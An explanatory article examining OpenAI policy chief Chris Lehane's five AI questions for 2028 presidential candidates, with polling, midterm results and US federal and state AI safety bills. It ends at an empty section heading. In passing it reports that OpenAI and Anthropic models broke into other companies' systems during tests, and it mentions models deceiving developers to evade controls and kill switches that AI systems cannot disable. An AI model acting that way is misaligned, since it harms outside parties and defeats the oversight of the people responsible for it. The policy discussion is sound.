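# OpenAI's five AI questions for the 2028 US presidential candidates

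## What are the five tests, and who is meant to pass them?

In November 2026, Chris Lehane, chief global affairs officer of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, set out five questions about artificial intelligence (AI) for potential candidates in the 2028 US presidential election. The questions concern safety and human control, taxes, children and jobs, affordability, and competition with China. Lehane expects AI to be the leading issue of the election and argues that candidates need an answer to all five questions.

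The five "tests" are Lehane's questions for presidential candidates, who have to answer with policies, and there is no pass mark. The word "tests" comes from the title that link previews show for Stanciuc's (2026) report on the technology site The Next Web, *OpenAI's policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028*. The headline above the article itself concerns data centers. People who work on AI usually use "test" to mean a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which developers score their models, so a reader who saw only the title might wrongly expect five things that OpenAI wants its systems to be able to do by 2028.

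### The five questions

Politico's account of Lehane's text, which the Romanian site DCNews relayed, and TechCrunch's, which the Italian site Key4biz summarized, agree on the substance. In plain terms, Lehane asks:

1. On safety and human control, in the wording of Lehane (2026), in *Special Edition: 2028 – The AI Election*: "How will you make sure AI stays safe and people stay in control?"
2. On taxes, how should the tax system change so that people in general gain from the wealth AI produces?
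3. On children and jobs, how would the candidate protect children who use AI and prepare students and workers for an economy that AI is changing?
4. On affordability, will AI make life cheaper for ordinary households?
5. On China, how would the candidate keep the United States ahead in AI?

The safety question is largely about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Much of the argument over it concerns independent evaluation, in which people who do not work for a model's developer test the model's abilities and safeguards. The tax question stems from a worry about the labor share, the part of national income that employees receive as wages and benefits. The question on children also covers AI companions, which are chatbots designed or used as friends, partners or confidants.

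Data centers affect both affordability and competition with China. They are buildings full of computers, and the ones at issue here mainly train and run AI models. Local opponents blame them for higher electricity bills, and some politicians want a moratorium on building new ones. Lehane replies that the country needs the computing power to stay ahead of China.

None of the questions is specifically about military AI, surveillance or copyright, though a candidate could raise the first two when discussing human control. The choice of questions also tilts the debate a little. For example, a candidate could propose pausing the development of frontier models in answer to the safety question, but the China question already implies an objection to a pause.

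### From private memo to published essay

Lehane first circulated his argument privately, as a memo. DCNews, relaying an anonymous source's account to Politico, reports that about six possible candidates received it, along with some members of Congress and other influential political figures. IT之家's *OpenAI 喊话 2028 美大选候选人*, a Chinese relay of a Business Insider report, gives the same figure and also credits it to one unnamed person, so the two accounts probably share an origin. Neither names a recipient, so it is unclear whether Lehane wrote to Republicans as well as Democrats, though he aims his sharpest warnings at Democrats.

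Within days, on November 2, Politico reported on the memo and published it in full. On November 3, Americans voted in the midterm elections, which fall halfway through a president's four-year term and fill every seat in the House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. Democrats won control of both chambers (Jolyen, *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election*). On November 4, OpenAI published the essay under the memo's title, "2028: The AI Election", in The Prompt, its global affairs team's newsletter.

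OpenAI may well have planned this before Politico obtained the memo. On November 1, *Behind the Curtain*, a column for the news site Axios (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), described a campaign aimed partly at prospective 2028 candidates that the company would start right after the midterms. Lehane and his team had been collecting proposals for it since August, including mandatory safeguards for the most powerful AI systems, agreements with the communities that host data centers, help for workers and small businesses, and global standards shaped by the United States.

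It is harder to say how far the essay commits OpenAI. The newsletter introduces it as a "personal essay", Lehane writes in the first person, and OpenAI declined Politico's request for comment on the memo. The company has therefore not formally adopted the text and could disown any line that became awkward. But Lehane's job is to speak for OpenAI on policy, the company published the essay in its own newsletter, and he used much the same language about people staying in control when he described OpenAI's plans to VandeHei and Allen. The same ambiguity arose in January 2026, when Lehane published a similar essay for midterm candidates and said he was sharing the advice in a personal capacity. Jones (2026), in *OpenAI lays out policy roadmap for US midterm elections*, nonetheless treated it as OpenAI's. It seems sensible to read the policy content of the November essay the same way, though the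 electoral advice is more plausibly Lehane's own.

### Lehane's role and OpenAI's stake

Lehane spent much of his career in Democratic politics, working in Bill Clinton's White House and as press secretary to Vice President Al Gore. According to *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, Lapowsky's profile for the AI policy publication Transformer, he later helped Airbnb fight local housing rules and then moved to the cryptocurrency industry. There he set up Fairshake, a super PAC, which is a US political group that may spend without limit on elections but may not give money to candidates. He joined OpenAI in early 2024 and took over its global policy work that August. An OpenAI spokesperson told Lapowsky that Lehane "leads our policy team", and Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* called him the company's top lobbyist.

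Possible candidates who open a memo from Lehane will also know about Leading the Future, a second super PAC, which spends on elections to influence AI policy. Lehane advised its founders when they were setting it up, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna have donated $25 million to it. OpenAI says that it neither funds nor directs the group and that Lehane is not currently involved, and Lehane has told reporters that he dislikes some of its tactics. But Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that the head of an affiliated organization, Build American AI, named OpenAI in a text message as one of his four funders. OpenAI and Leading the Future both deny that OpenAI funded Build American AI.

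OpenAI's commercial interest is clearest on data centers. In October 2025, OpenAI told the White House science office that it was on course to secure its full commitment of $500 billion and 10 gigawatts of data-center capacity (OpenAI 2025). One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A national moratorium on building data centers would obstruct that plan. Lehane has also signed a letter urging Congress and the administration to deal with what he calls a "strategic compute shortage". When he warns candidates that the country could lose its lead over China if building stops, he is also defending his employer's largest investment.

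Wider use of AI would also help OpenAI. Lehane's answer to job losses, according to Key4biz, relies mainly on training and access to AI tools, and he opposes keeping AI out of public schools. Both policies could bring the company more users. Writing about an earlier OpenAI policy paper, a critic in The New Republic's *Sam Altman Is Giving OpenAI a Makeover to Woo Democrats* argued that calling AI an economic necessity is also a good way to win paying subscribers.

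Federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, would spare AI companies from following different rules in different states. In March 2025, Lehane discussed a list of priorities at the White House that included preemption of state AI laws, according to a summary of Axios reporting by the Revolving Door Project, a group that monitors corporate influence on government. OpenAI has since changed its approach and, with Congress deadlocked, now backs certain state safety laws as models for a later federal one, a strategy Lehane calls "reverse federalism".

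A policy that benefits OpenAI can still be a good one, and some of Lehane's recommendations would burden the company. He calls for enforceable safety standards, independent evaluation, public oversight and the power to restrict or shut down a dangerous system. These rules would bind OpenAI along with its competitors, and limits on children's use of AI companions could lose it customers. A candidate therefore has more reason to discount his advice on data centers, where the policy matches the company's growth plan, than his advice on safety. Even on safety, much would depend on the details of the rules and on whether a federal standard replaced stricter state laws.

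OpenAI also spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, nearly double its earlier level, according to the Common Dreams opinion piece *Big AI is Blitzing Washington*. Anthropic, a rival developer, spent $3.53 million.

### The third path

Lehane wants candidates to fit their five answers into a single philosophy, which he calls a third path. He places it between people who would let AI advance "without speed limits" and people who would leave control of AI to a "self-appointed elite", but he denies that it is a compromise between them. He says the aim is a new social contract on the scale of Franklin D. Roosevelt's New Deal, in which people use AI to gain more control over their own lives and human judgment is final.

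Lehane had described the two opposing camps more fully in January, in *Special Edition: How to Win as an AI Populist*. In his account, the "accelerationists" expect the market to sort out any disruption and promise a future of cheap goods and optional work. He says the "doomer elites" predict mass job losses and conclude that a small group of established decision-makers should keep AI under tight control. Lehane opposes both camps, and few people in the debate would accept either description of themselves. VandeHei and Allen call the division into doomers and accelerationists artificial.

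Lehane does not say whom he means by the self-appointed elite, but a later dispute suggests he may have meant Anthropic. Mills (2026) reported in the November 25 Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that executives at other companies, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, were objecting to a view said to be common inside Anthropic, that humanity should hand some decisions to AI systems far more intelligent than people. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often argued in public for human control. The match with Lehane's phrase is loose, because he refers to a few people keeping control of AI, while the view Mills describes is about people giving up control to AI.

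Lehane also changed what he meant by the "third path" during 2026. In January he contrasted it with the approach of those who wanted to slow or stop AI, which he likened to Europe's. By November he was calling for speed limits himself. By these he means mandatory safeguards on the most powerful systems, strong enough for people to stay in charge of them, and not necessarily a cap on the pace of progress. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry's power, noticed a similar shift from OpenAI's 2025 agenda, which had centered on faster development and fewer regulatory obstacles. The phrase therefore identifies Lehane's chosen opponents better than the laws he would pass, which are clearer from his answers to the individual questions.

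### The contest for 2028

Americans choose a president in two stages. Each major party first picks one nominee through state contests, most of them primaries, in which voters choose among the party's candidates. Some states restrict a party's primary to its registered supporters, and others let any voter take part. The results determine how many delegates each candidate has at the party's national convention in the summer, where the delegates formally choose the nominee. The nominees then compete in the general election on November 7, 2028, and the winner takes office in January 2029.

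The first states normally vote early in the election year, but candidates usually declare the year before, in this case 2027, and spend that year raising money, hiring staff and debating. VandeHei and Allen expected the field to begin forming on November 4, 2026, the day after the midterms, which turned out to be the day the essay appeared. Lehane was trying to reach candidates before they had settled their positions.

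No sitting president will be running in 2028, because the Constitution bars Donald Trump from being elected a third time. The Republicans hold the vice presidency, which often gives its occupant a head start. The Democrats have no obvious heir, and Lehane calls their primary the first "truly wide-open" one since 1992. That is debatable, since large Democratic fields also competed in 2004 and 2020, but an unusual number of Democrats have a reason to look for a position on AI that sets them apart.

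Primary voters tend to be fewer and more partisan than general-election voters, so a promise that wins a nomination can hurt the candidate in November. Lehane fears that Democrats will make such a promise by backing a moratorium on data centers, and he compares this to the 2002 vote for war in Iraq. The forum post *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* also stresses the primaries, but out of fear that AI could kill everyone. It argues that nominees of both parties will talk cautiously about AI by default, so voters who want real caution have to secure it earlier, when they choose between candidates of the same party.

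In August 2026, Climate Power, a group that backs Democrats, sent the party's 2028 hopefuls its own memo, according to Axios' *Climate group presses Dems to seize on data center backlash* (2026). The group advised them to use the public anger over data centers that Lehane wants them to resist.

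## Will AI decide the 2028 election, and what do voters want?

Lehane opens his essay by stating that AI is already the number-one issue of 2028. He is making two predictions, that AI will be far more capable by then and that voters will care about it more than anything else. The evidence on capability is much stronger than the evidence on voters, and AI could easily improve that much while voters still care more about the cost of living.

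### How capable AI may be by 2028

In October 2025, OpenAI set a goal of building, by March 2028, an AI system that could do research entirely by itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reports that Altman and OpenAI's chief researcher, Jakub Pachocki, now write only that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing "a significant fraction of our research" alongside human researchers. That is a much easier goal, and because they put no number on "significant", outsiders will find it hard to tell whether OpenAI has reached it.

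In *The Coming AI Backlash*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US foreign-policy research organization, cites two studies that found the capabilities of leading models doubling about every four months since 2024. McGuire calculates that the best models will be 250 times more capable by the 2028 election. That would take about eight doublings, or 32 months at a steady rate. The figure also depends heavily on how the studies measure capability. Estimates like these usually track the length of the tasks a model can finish, and a model that can handle tasks 250 times longer would not necessarily disrupt people's lives 250 times as much.

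There is some reason to discount Altman and Pachocki's forecast, because their company gains when investors and governments expect rapid progress. But Lehane's argument doesn't depend on AI taking over OpenAI's research, only on AI being considerably more powerful in two years, which would be true even if progress slowed a lot.

The forecasts leave open how much of this voters will feel. The Decoder suggests that deploying AI inside organizations is proving far harder than offering people a chatbot, and that adoption may be slower than the AI companies need. A lab could reach its research goal in March 2028 when most voters' jobs and bills had changed little since the year before.

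### Where voters rank AI

McGuire also thinks AI policy will be the most important issue of 2028, which matters because he doesn't work for an AI company. He admits that most Americans would find the claim absurd. He says AI was a "total nonfactor" in the 2024 election, and it was missing from the polling company Gallup's latest list of the issues voters considered most important.

AI's importance to voters had risen by the midterms. Lehane says he has seen polling in which 65% of voters said AI would be important to their choices in 2026. He apparently didn't run the poll himself, and he doesn't say who did or give the question, sample or dates with the figure.

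The independent polls put AI lower, partly because their questions set a higher bar for importance. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, 35% of adults included AI among the most important issues in their vote, against 85% for the economy and 64% for the war in Iran, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). In a Gallup poll that month, 30% of registered voters called data-center construction extremely important to their vote for Congress. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) puts the economy, healthcare and the Iran war at the top of Gallup's results. Data centers were one point above climate change, which came last of the 11 topics at 29%, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections*.

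A Reuters/Ipsos poll on the eve of the 2026 midterms shows how much the form of a question matters. *Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* (2026) reports that 42% of registered voters called limiting the construction of data centers very important or the most important issue. But when asked which issue would most decide their vote, 48% named the cost of living, 26% democratic norms and 13% immigration. The remaining 13% includes people who weren't sure and those who named any other issue, including AI.

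| Poll | What it measured | Economy or cost of living | AI or data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polling Lehane has seen, undated | AI important to 2026 choices | not given | 65% (AI) |
| AP-NORC, October 8–12 | Among the most important issues in the vote | 85% (economy) | 35% (AI) |
| Gallup, October 1–19 | Extremely important to the vote | 50% (economy) | 30% (data-center construction) |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October 29–November 2 | Top issue in deciding the vote | 48% (cost of living) | at most 13% |

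In a survey of 3,917 registered voters by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organization, majorities rated at least six issues as very important to their vote (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026, *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*). Because voters can call many issues important, AI would be the number-one issue only if it ranked first when they could pick just one.

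Some polls look better for Lehane. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that Blue Rose Research, the firm of the Democratic pollster David Shor, found AI to be a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion. This conflicts less with the other polls than it seems to, since Gallup's voters also ranked climate change below data centers. Harbath's *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, a summary of polling for the Rainey Center, a US policy group, reports that 81% of voters think it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. This directly supports Lehane's advice that candidates should prepare answers, but it supports his ranking less strongly because the question combines AI with jobs and doesn't make voters choose between this plan and plans for other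 issues.

### What happened in the midterms

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centers were a major factor for over half of midterm voters in exit polls, though not the most important issue. Large majorities opposed having one built in their community, both nationally and in every Senate battleground.

In the AP Voter Poll, a survey of about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, about 4 in 10 called the economy the most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026). So although AI mattered to many people's votes, at most a minority considered it the most important issue.

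It is harder to tell whether the issue changed any votes. CBS News (2026) reports that most opponents of data centers backed Democrats, and that Ohio voters who opposed one in their community voted for Sherrod Brown. It also reports that some Democrats who campaigned hard on the subject won, including Brown in the Ohio Senate race and Gina Hinojosa in the Texas governor's race. But Democrats were already more hostile to data centers than Republicans, so this pattern would appear even if nobody had switched parties over the issue. Most Republicans also opposed a local data center but still mostly voted Republican.

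Voters had other reasons to turn against the party in power. In a separate analysis, CBS News (2026) calls the election a referendum on Trump and links the Democratic gains to frustration with the economy. In the AP Voter Poll, about 4 in 10 voters said they were using their vote for Congress to express opposition to Trump (Boston 25 News, *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*, 2026).

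A post-election Hart Research poll gave Democrats a 21-point edge on AI data centers among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Climate Power, which publicized the result, has an interest in showing that the issue wins votes. Axios reported that the group had advised the party's 2028 hopefuls in August to use public anger over data centers. The parties looked about even on AI more broadly before the election. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults in September, found that 23% trusted Democrats more on AI and 21% trusted Republicans more, a gap well within the margin of error. The largest group, 39%, trusted neither party to do a good job.

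Lehane's best-known claim about the campaign is that, by early October, one in five ads aired by Democratic candidates or groups mentioned data centers. The nearest independent check is the public broadcaster NPR's analysis of data from AdImpact, a company that tracks political advertising. Campaigns and outside groups spent more than $45 million on ads mentioning data centers between January and early September, according to MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026). This confirms that there were many such ads, but it can't confirm Lehane's figure because NPR measured spending, included Republican ads, and its data ended a month earlier.

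Stanciuc reports from the memo that the vast majority of October's critical Democratic ads ran in a few states, mainly Michigan, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Texas, where companies are planning and building data centers. The national figure of one in five therefore overstates how much most Americans heard about the issue. But Michigan and Pennsylvania are presidential swing states, so data centers could matter more in 2028 than their national ranking suggests.

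Opposition to data centers seems to reflect views about AI, and not only concerns about noise, water and electricity bills. Lehane calls data centers a proxy for concerns about affordability, corporate power and the loss of local control, and Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* similarly describes them as a "convenient proxy" for larger debates about the future. CBS News found that most voters expect AI to do more harm than good and that these voters oppose data centers in their community, while those who think AI will help society are more open to them. Still, someone who objects to a nearby data center may have no strong view on how a president should regulate frontier models.

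The midterm ranking may not carry over to 2028. Trump won't be on the ballot, and the war and fuel prices may have faded, which would leave room for another issue. Politicians are also pushing AI up the agenda. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that 21 potential Democratic contenders nearly quadrupled their mentions of technology on X between January and mid-October. The analysis came from Upswing, a research firm working for Reset Tech, which campaigns for technology regulation. It counted messages about phone bans in schools as well as AI.

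Still, the economy starts far ahead. AI is most likely to become the top issue through its effect on the economy, and polls could easily miss that. If AI were putting large numbers of people out of work in 2028, many voters would tell a pollster that their main concern was jobs. Lehane allows for this by adding that nobody yet knows how AI will show up in the campaign, but that makes his prediction hard to prove wrong. A stricter prediction would be that more voters will choose AI than any other issue when they can name only one. That looks unlikely based on the 2026 figures, unless AI first causes a visible shock to employment or security.

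AI could decide the election even if it isn't voters' top issue. In a close race, a small group of voters in two or three states can change the result if they care enough about an issue to switch parties. An issue can also decide a primary in which the candidates agree about most other things. So even a candidate who thinks Lehane has exaggerated how high AI ranks has good reason to work out a position on it.

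### What voters want from AI policy

Lehane cites two results, apparently from polling he ran himself, to show what that position should be. Voters preferred a politician who leads the party on AI policy over one who follows the party's line, by 25 points. While 24% would pause AI development, 66% would let it continue, including 53% of all voters who also want tighter safeguards and more oversight. He again gives no question wording, sample or dates.

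The 25-point margin is weak evidence of which AI policies voters want. "Leads" is a more flattering word than "follows", and a voter who wants to ban data centers could choose the leader as readily as one who wants to build more.

The figures on development are more informative, but they support different conclusions depending on how they are grouped. Lehane counts the 53% who want development to continue with stronger safeguards as supporters of continued development, which gives him a majority of 66% to 24% against a pause. Only 13% want development to continue without stronger safeguards. Adding the 53% to the 24% who favor a pause gives 77% who want either stronger safeguards or a pause. The remaining 10% chose neither or gave no answer. Both groupings are accurate, but a candidate who saw only Lehane's might conclude that voters are fairly relaxed about AI, when those who want more caution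 outnumber those content with present safeguards by about six to one.

Independent polls point the same way. For *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Quinnipiac University Poll surveyed 1,202 adults in late September and offered them four options on the pace of AI development. Thirty percent said companies should stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% said companies should slow down. The sum, 77%, matches Lehane's total only by coincidence, since someone can want stronger safeguards without wanting slower progress. Quinnipiac came closer to testing that trade-off when it asked whether companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Eighty-six percent supported this and 9% opposed it.

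In AP-NORC's September survey, 64% of respondents thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and about a quarter at the right pace. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said it was developing too quickly.

Support for a pause depends heavily on how the question is worded. A CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 adults, also in September, found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely and most wanted to slow it down, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Quinnipiac's 30% is consistent with this because its question described a halt that would end once someone had evaluated the systems, which is easier to support than stopping for good. Lehane's 24% lies between the two results, but without his wording we can't tell which kind of halt his respondents were rejecting. He is probably right that most voters don't want a pause, but that doesn't mean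 they want AI development to continue at its present speed.

Poll results on competition with China also seem to conflict. Most people in the CBS News poll agreed that the United States needs to develop AI faster than China does. AP-NORC instead asked how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. About 8 in 10 adults rated human control as extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, but slightly under half said it of competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Many people apparently want the country to stay ahead, but not at the expense of safety or jobs, so a candidate who relied on either poll alone would misjudge them.

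Support for regulation is broad enough to attract politicians of both parties. About 7 in 10 voters told Quinnipiac they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supports stricter guardrails for AI, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). Such questions tend to exaggerate an issue's power, because respondents give up nothing by agreeing and the imaginary candidate has no party. Majority support for "guardrails" also doesn't settle which rules to write or who should enforce them. Voters' distrust of AI companies' leaders is clearer, since 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in them, including 45% who had none. Voters may like much of Lehane's policy advice and still be wary of a candidate who appears to have taken it from OpenAI.

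### Whether familiarity will soften opinion

Lehane expects fear to shape public opinion of AI less in 2028 than it does today, though he accepts that concerns about safety and jobs will remain. By his figures, about one American in two now uses AI a few times a week or more often, and regular users tend to trust it more than people who seldom or never touch it. He expects more voters to have firsthand experience of AI's benefits by 2028.

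His usage figure is plausible, since Harbath reports that 53% of voters use an AI tool at least once a week. The difference in trust is plausible too, but he can't infer from it that using AI makes people trust it more. People who like AI are more likely to start using it and keep using it, so users would trust it more even if using it changed nobody's mind. Age, education or occupation could also affect both use and trust.

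Suppose half of 100 voters use AI regularly, and that 50% of these users trust it but only 20% of the others do. Then 35 of the 100 trust AI. If using AI creates trust, and everyone becomes a regular user by 2028, the number who trust it should rise to 50. If instead the people who already trusted AI were the first to use it, the number stays at 35, and trust among users falls from 50% to 35% as the others join them. Researchers can't distinguish these cases with a survey taken at one time. They would have to follow the same people before and after they began using AI, or give access to a randomly chosen group and compare it with a group without access.

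The indirect evidence doesn't favor Lehane. If familiarity reassured people, young adults should be relatively calm, since AP-NORC has found that they are leading AI adoption. Yet in its September poll, people under 30 expressed more concern about AI than people over 60. Politics may explain part of this, because young voters leaned heavily Democratic in 2026 and Democrats worry more about the pace of AI. CBS News, however, found that views did not closely follow age or party.

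Opinion hasn't softened over time either. Quinnipiac found in September that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Opposition to data centers rose from 49% in an Annenberg poll early in the year to 61% in the summer, according to PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. Quinnipiac ran its September poll soon after warnings about rogue AI agents, so bad news may have offset an improvement in opinion from greater familiarity. But candidates can't count on less bad news about AI in the two years before the 2028 election.

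People may also come to like AI as a tool while disliking its effect on the country. In the CBS News poll, more workers thought AI would make their own jobs easier than harder, even though they tended to think it would reduce the number of jobs overall. Using AI more could strengthen the first opinion without changing the second, which is the one that bears on policy. McGuire expects a backlash to grow as AI's disruptions affect voters personally. He and Lehane both think people will know AI far better by 2028, but for some that experience will include losing a job to it.

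## How can AI be kept safe and people kept in control?

Lehane's first question is "How will you make sure AI stays safe and people stay in control?" Key4biz's *Vittoria dei Democratici e rivolta contro i data center, OpenAI cambia registro* reports that his own answer is enforceable safety standards, independent evaluation, public oversight, and a power to restrict an AI system or, in the most extreme cases, shut it down.

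Few presidential candidates would object in principle to keeping AI safe and people in control. The disagreements start when legislators have to decide who sets the standard, who does the testing, what has to happen before the government steps in, and who can order a halt. By December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals, and California, New York and Illinois had passed narrower laws.

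### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three federal proposals: the FRONTIER Act, which Democratic representative Lori Trahan has revised since its introduction in July; the MONITOR Act, from Democratic senator Adam Schiff; and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, from two House Democrats and one House Republican. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Some details of FRONTIER in the table come from the July version, as described in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

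| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE (draft) | California, New York, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards | No binding federal safety standards | Release needs federal approval | Models must meet government standards | Developers publish their own safety plans |
| Testers | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent auditors, in Illinois |
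| Trigger for action | "Imminent catastrophic risk" (July version) | Planned release of an advanced model | Planned internal or external use of a model | Serious incident, which the developer must report |
| Power to halt | Commerce secretary (July version) | Commerce regulator, by refusing approval | Commerce secretary | Not among the main provisions |

Lehane's call for enforceable standards fits the SAFE draft best. FRONTIER mostly regulates what companies disclose. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the July version would require frontier developers to disclose information about their models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents to the government and let outside organizations review their work. A company could presumably comply by writing a plan and following it, even if the plan accepted more risk than the government would.

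All three proposals include independent evaluation but differ on who should do it. Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat with a rival bill, argues that private testing organizations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Private testers might hire experts more easily than the government could, because they can pay industry salaries. But they would have a reason to be lenient if developers chose and paid them, as companies choose and pay their financial auditors.

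In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) asked Congress to require evaluations by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, and to have CAISI build up a supply of independent assessors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), apparently a commentary on OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, questions the need for a new private industry of assessors. It suggests that with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent.

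The most important difference between the bills may be how they treat a model when nobody is sure it is safe. Suppose evaluators think there is a 1% to 20% chance that a new model could help criminals take down a power grid. Under MONITOR, the developer needs approval, so the regulator could hold the model back until the tests improved. Under the July version of FRONTIER, the developer could go ahead unless the commerce secretary found an "imminent catastrophic risk", which would be hard to show from such an uncertain result.

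The regulator's staffing could matter as much as the wording of the law. Gottheimer's bill would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and would let the developer release it if the government missed the deadline. An understaffed agency would therefore approve models by default. Under a licensing system like MONITOR's, an understaffed agency would leave developers waiting, and they would press Congress to weaken the law.

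Rules that apply only when a company releases a model would also miss some dangers. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that month that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. SAFE would require testing before a company used a model internally. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill that came two days after OpenAI's disclosure, would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others and incidents outside structured testing, so it might not have applied to the breach that prompted it, according to details in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

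SAFE also goes beyond Lehane's four measures by making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. OpenAI's blueprint apparently accepts liability for severe harms, but the Institute for Security and Technology notes that the blueprint covers this in a single principle, with no workable standard. Yet the threat of paying damages may give companies a reason to take the other obligations seriously.

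Public oversight is the vaguest part of Lehane's answer, and how it worked in practice would depend largely on the candidate's own conduct in office. The secretaries of commerce and homeland security both answer to the president. A president who thought a model was vital to the economy could tell them not to stop it, and one with a grudge against a developer could push for a shutdown that the evidence didn't justify. A candidate who promises a shutdown power should also say who could challenge its use and how. For example, the candidate could propose requiring the government to publish its reasons and allowing a quick appeal to a court.

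The president can also veto these bills. Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself, and the accord that he and the leading AI executives signed in September is voluntary, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). His administration has been less permissive in practice. The White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, according to Hashim and colleagues, who think MONITOR would in effect formalize the administration's current approach.

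*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in January. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so they would need votes from about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. If the bills stall, the next president will decide whether they become law. Most of SAFE would take effect 18 months after enactment, or in July 2030 if a new president signed it in January 2029. The commerce secretary, however, would have emergency powers almost immediately after enactment.

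### State laws and preemption

The state laws in force or about to take effect rely mainly on disclosure. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), Lehane credits California's SB 53 with establishing the basic rules, New York's RAISE Act with showing that another state could adopt them, and Illinois's SB 315 with adding independent checks. The Illinois law requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and annual summaries of outside testing, according to Ars Technica's *Trump loses more control over AI regulation as Illinois passes landmark law* (2026). Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) that the law's independent audits start only in 2028.

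These laws differ from the federal proposals in what they count as dangerous. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the California and New York laws with the June draft that FRONTIER grew out of. The state laws count deaths or damage as a catastrophic risk only if they arise from a "single incident", so harm spread over many smaller incidents might not qualify. The federal draft had no such limit, and an event could be a critical safety incident without causing actual harm. But unlike the state laws, the draft left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls, one of the clearest warnings that people are losing control.

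California may soon go much further. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes recommendations from the outgoing governor, Gavin Newsom. They would let the state order an emergency shutdown, put every major developer under continuing independent evaluation and require kill switches that the company's own AI systems can't disable. The state could also cap the computing power a company uses to have AI do AI research. This plan is closer to Lehane's four measures than any of the three state laws is. None of it has passed, but the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through.

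A federal law could override such a plan or leave it in place, depending on whether Congress sets a floor or a ceiling for state rules. Suppose federal law gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident and New York gave them 72 hours. New York could keep its stricter deadline under a federal floor, but under a ceiling developers everywhere would have 15 days.

OpenAI's June agenda supports overriding state laws on frontier safety risks once a comprehensive federal framework exists, but all three federal proposals would let stronger state laws stand. FRONTIER would originally have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in several areas. Broadband Breakfast reports that under Trahan's November summary, the federal rules would instead be a minimum that states could exceed. A candidate could therefore adopt all four of Lehane's measures and still disagree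 with OpenAI about whether federal law should override state law, one of the main disputes in Congress.

Lehane argues that states lack the classified access and technical staff to judge national security risks, and that conflicting rules would divert money from safety work, especially at small companies. He has a point about testing, since a developer gains little from having several states run the same secret test. His case is weaker for reporting deadlines or shutdown powers, where a state could add protection without repeating federal work. It also assumes a strong federal law. Overriding California's rules with a law that has no binding safety standards could leave the public less protected.

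### Speed limits

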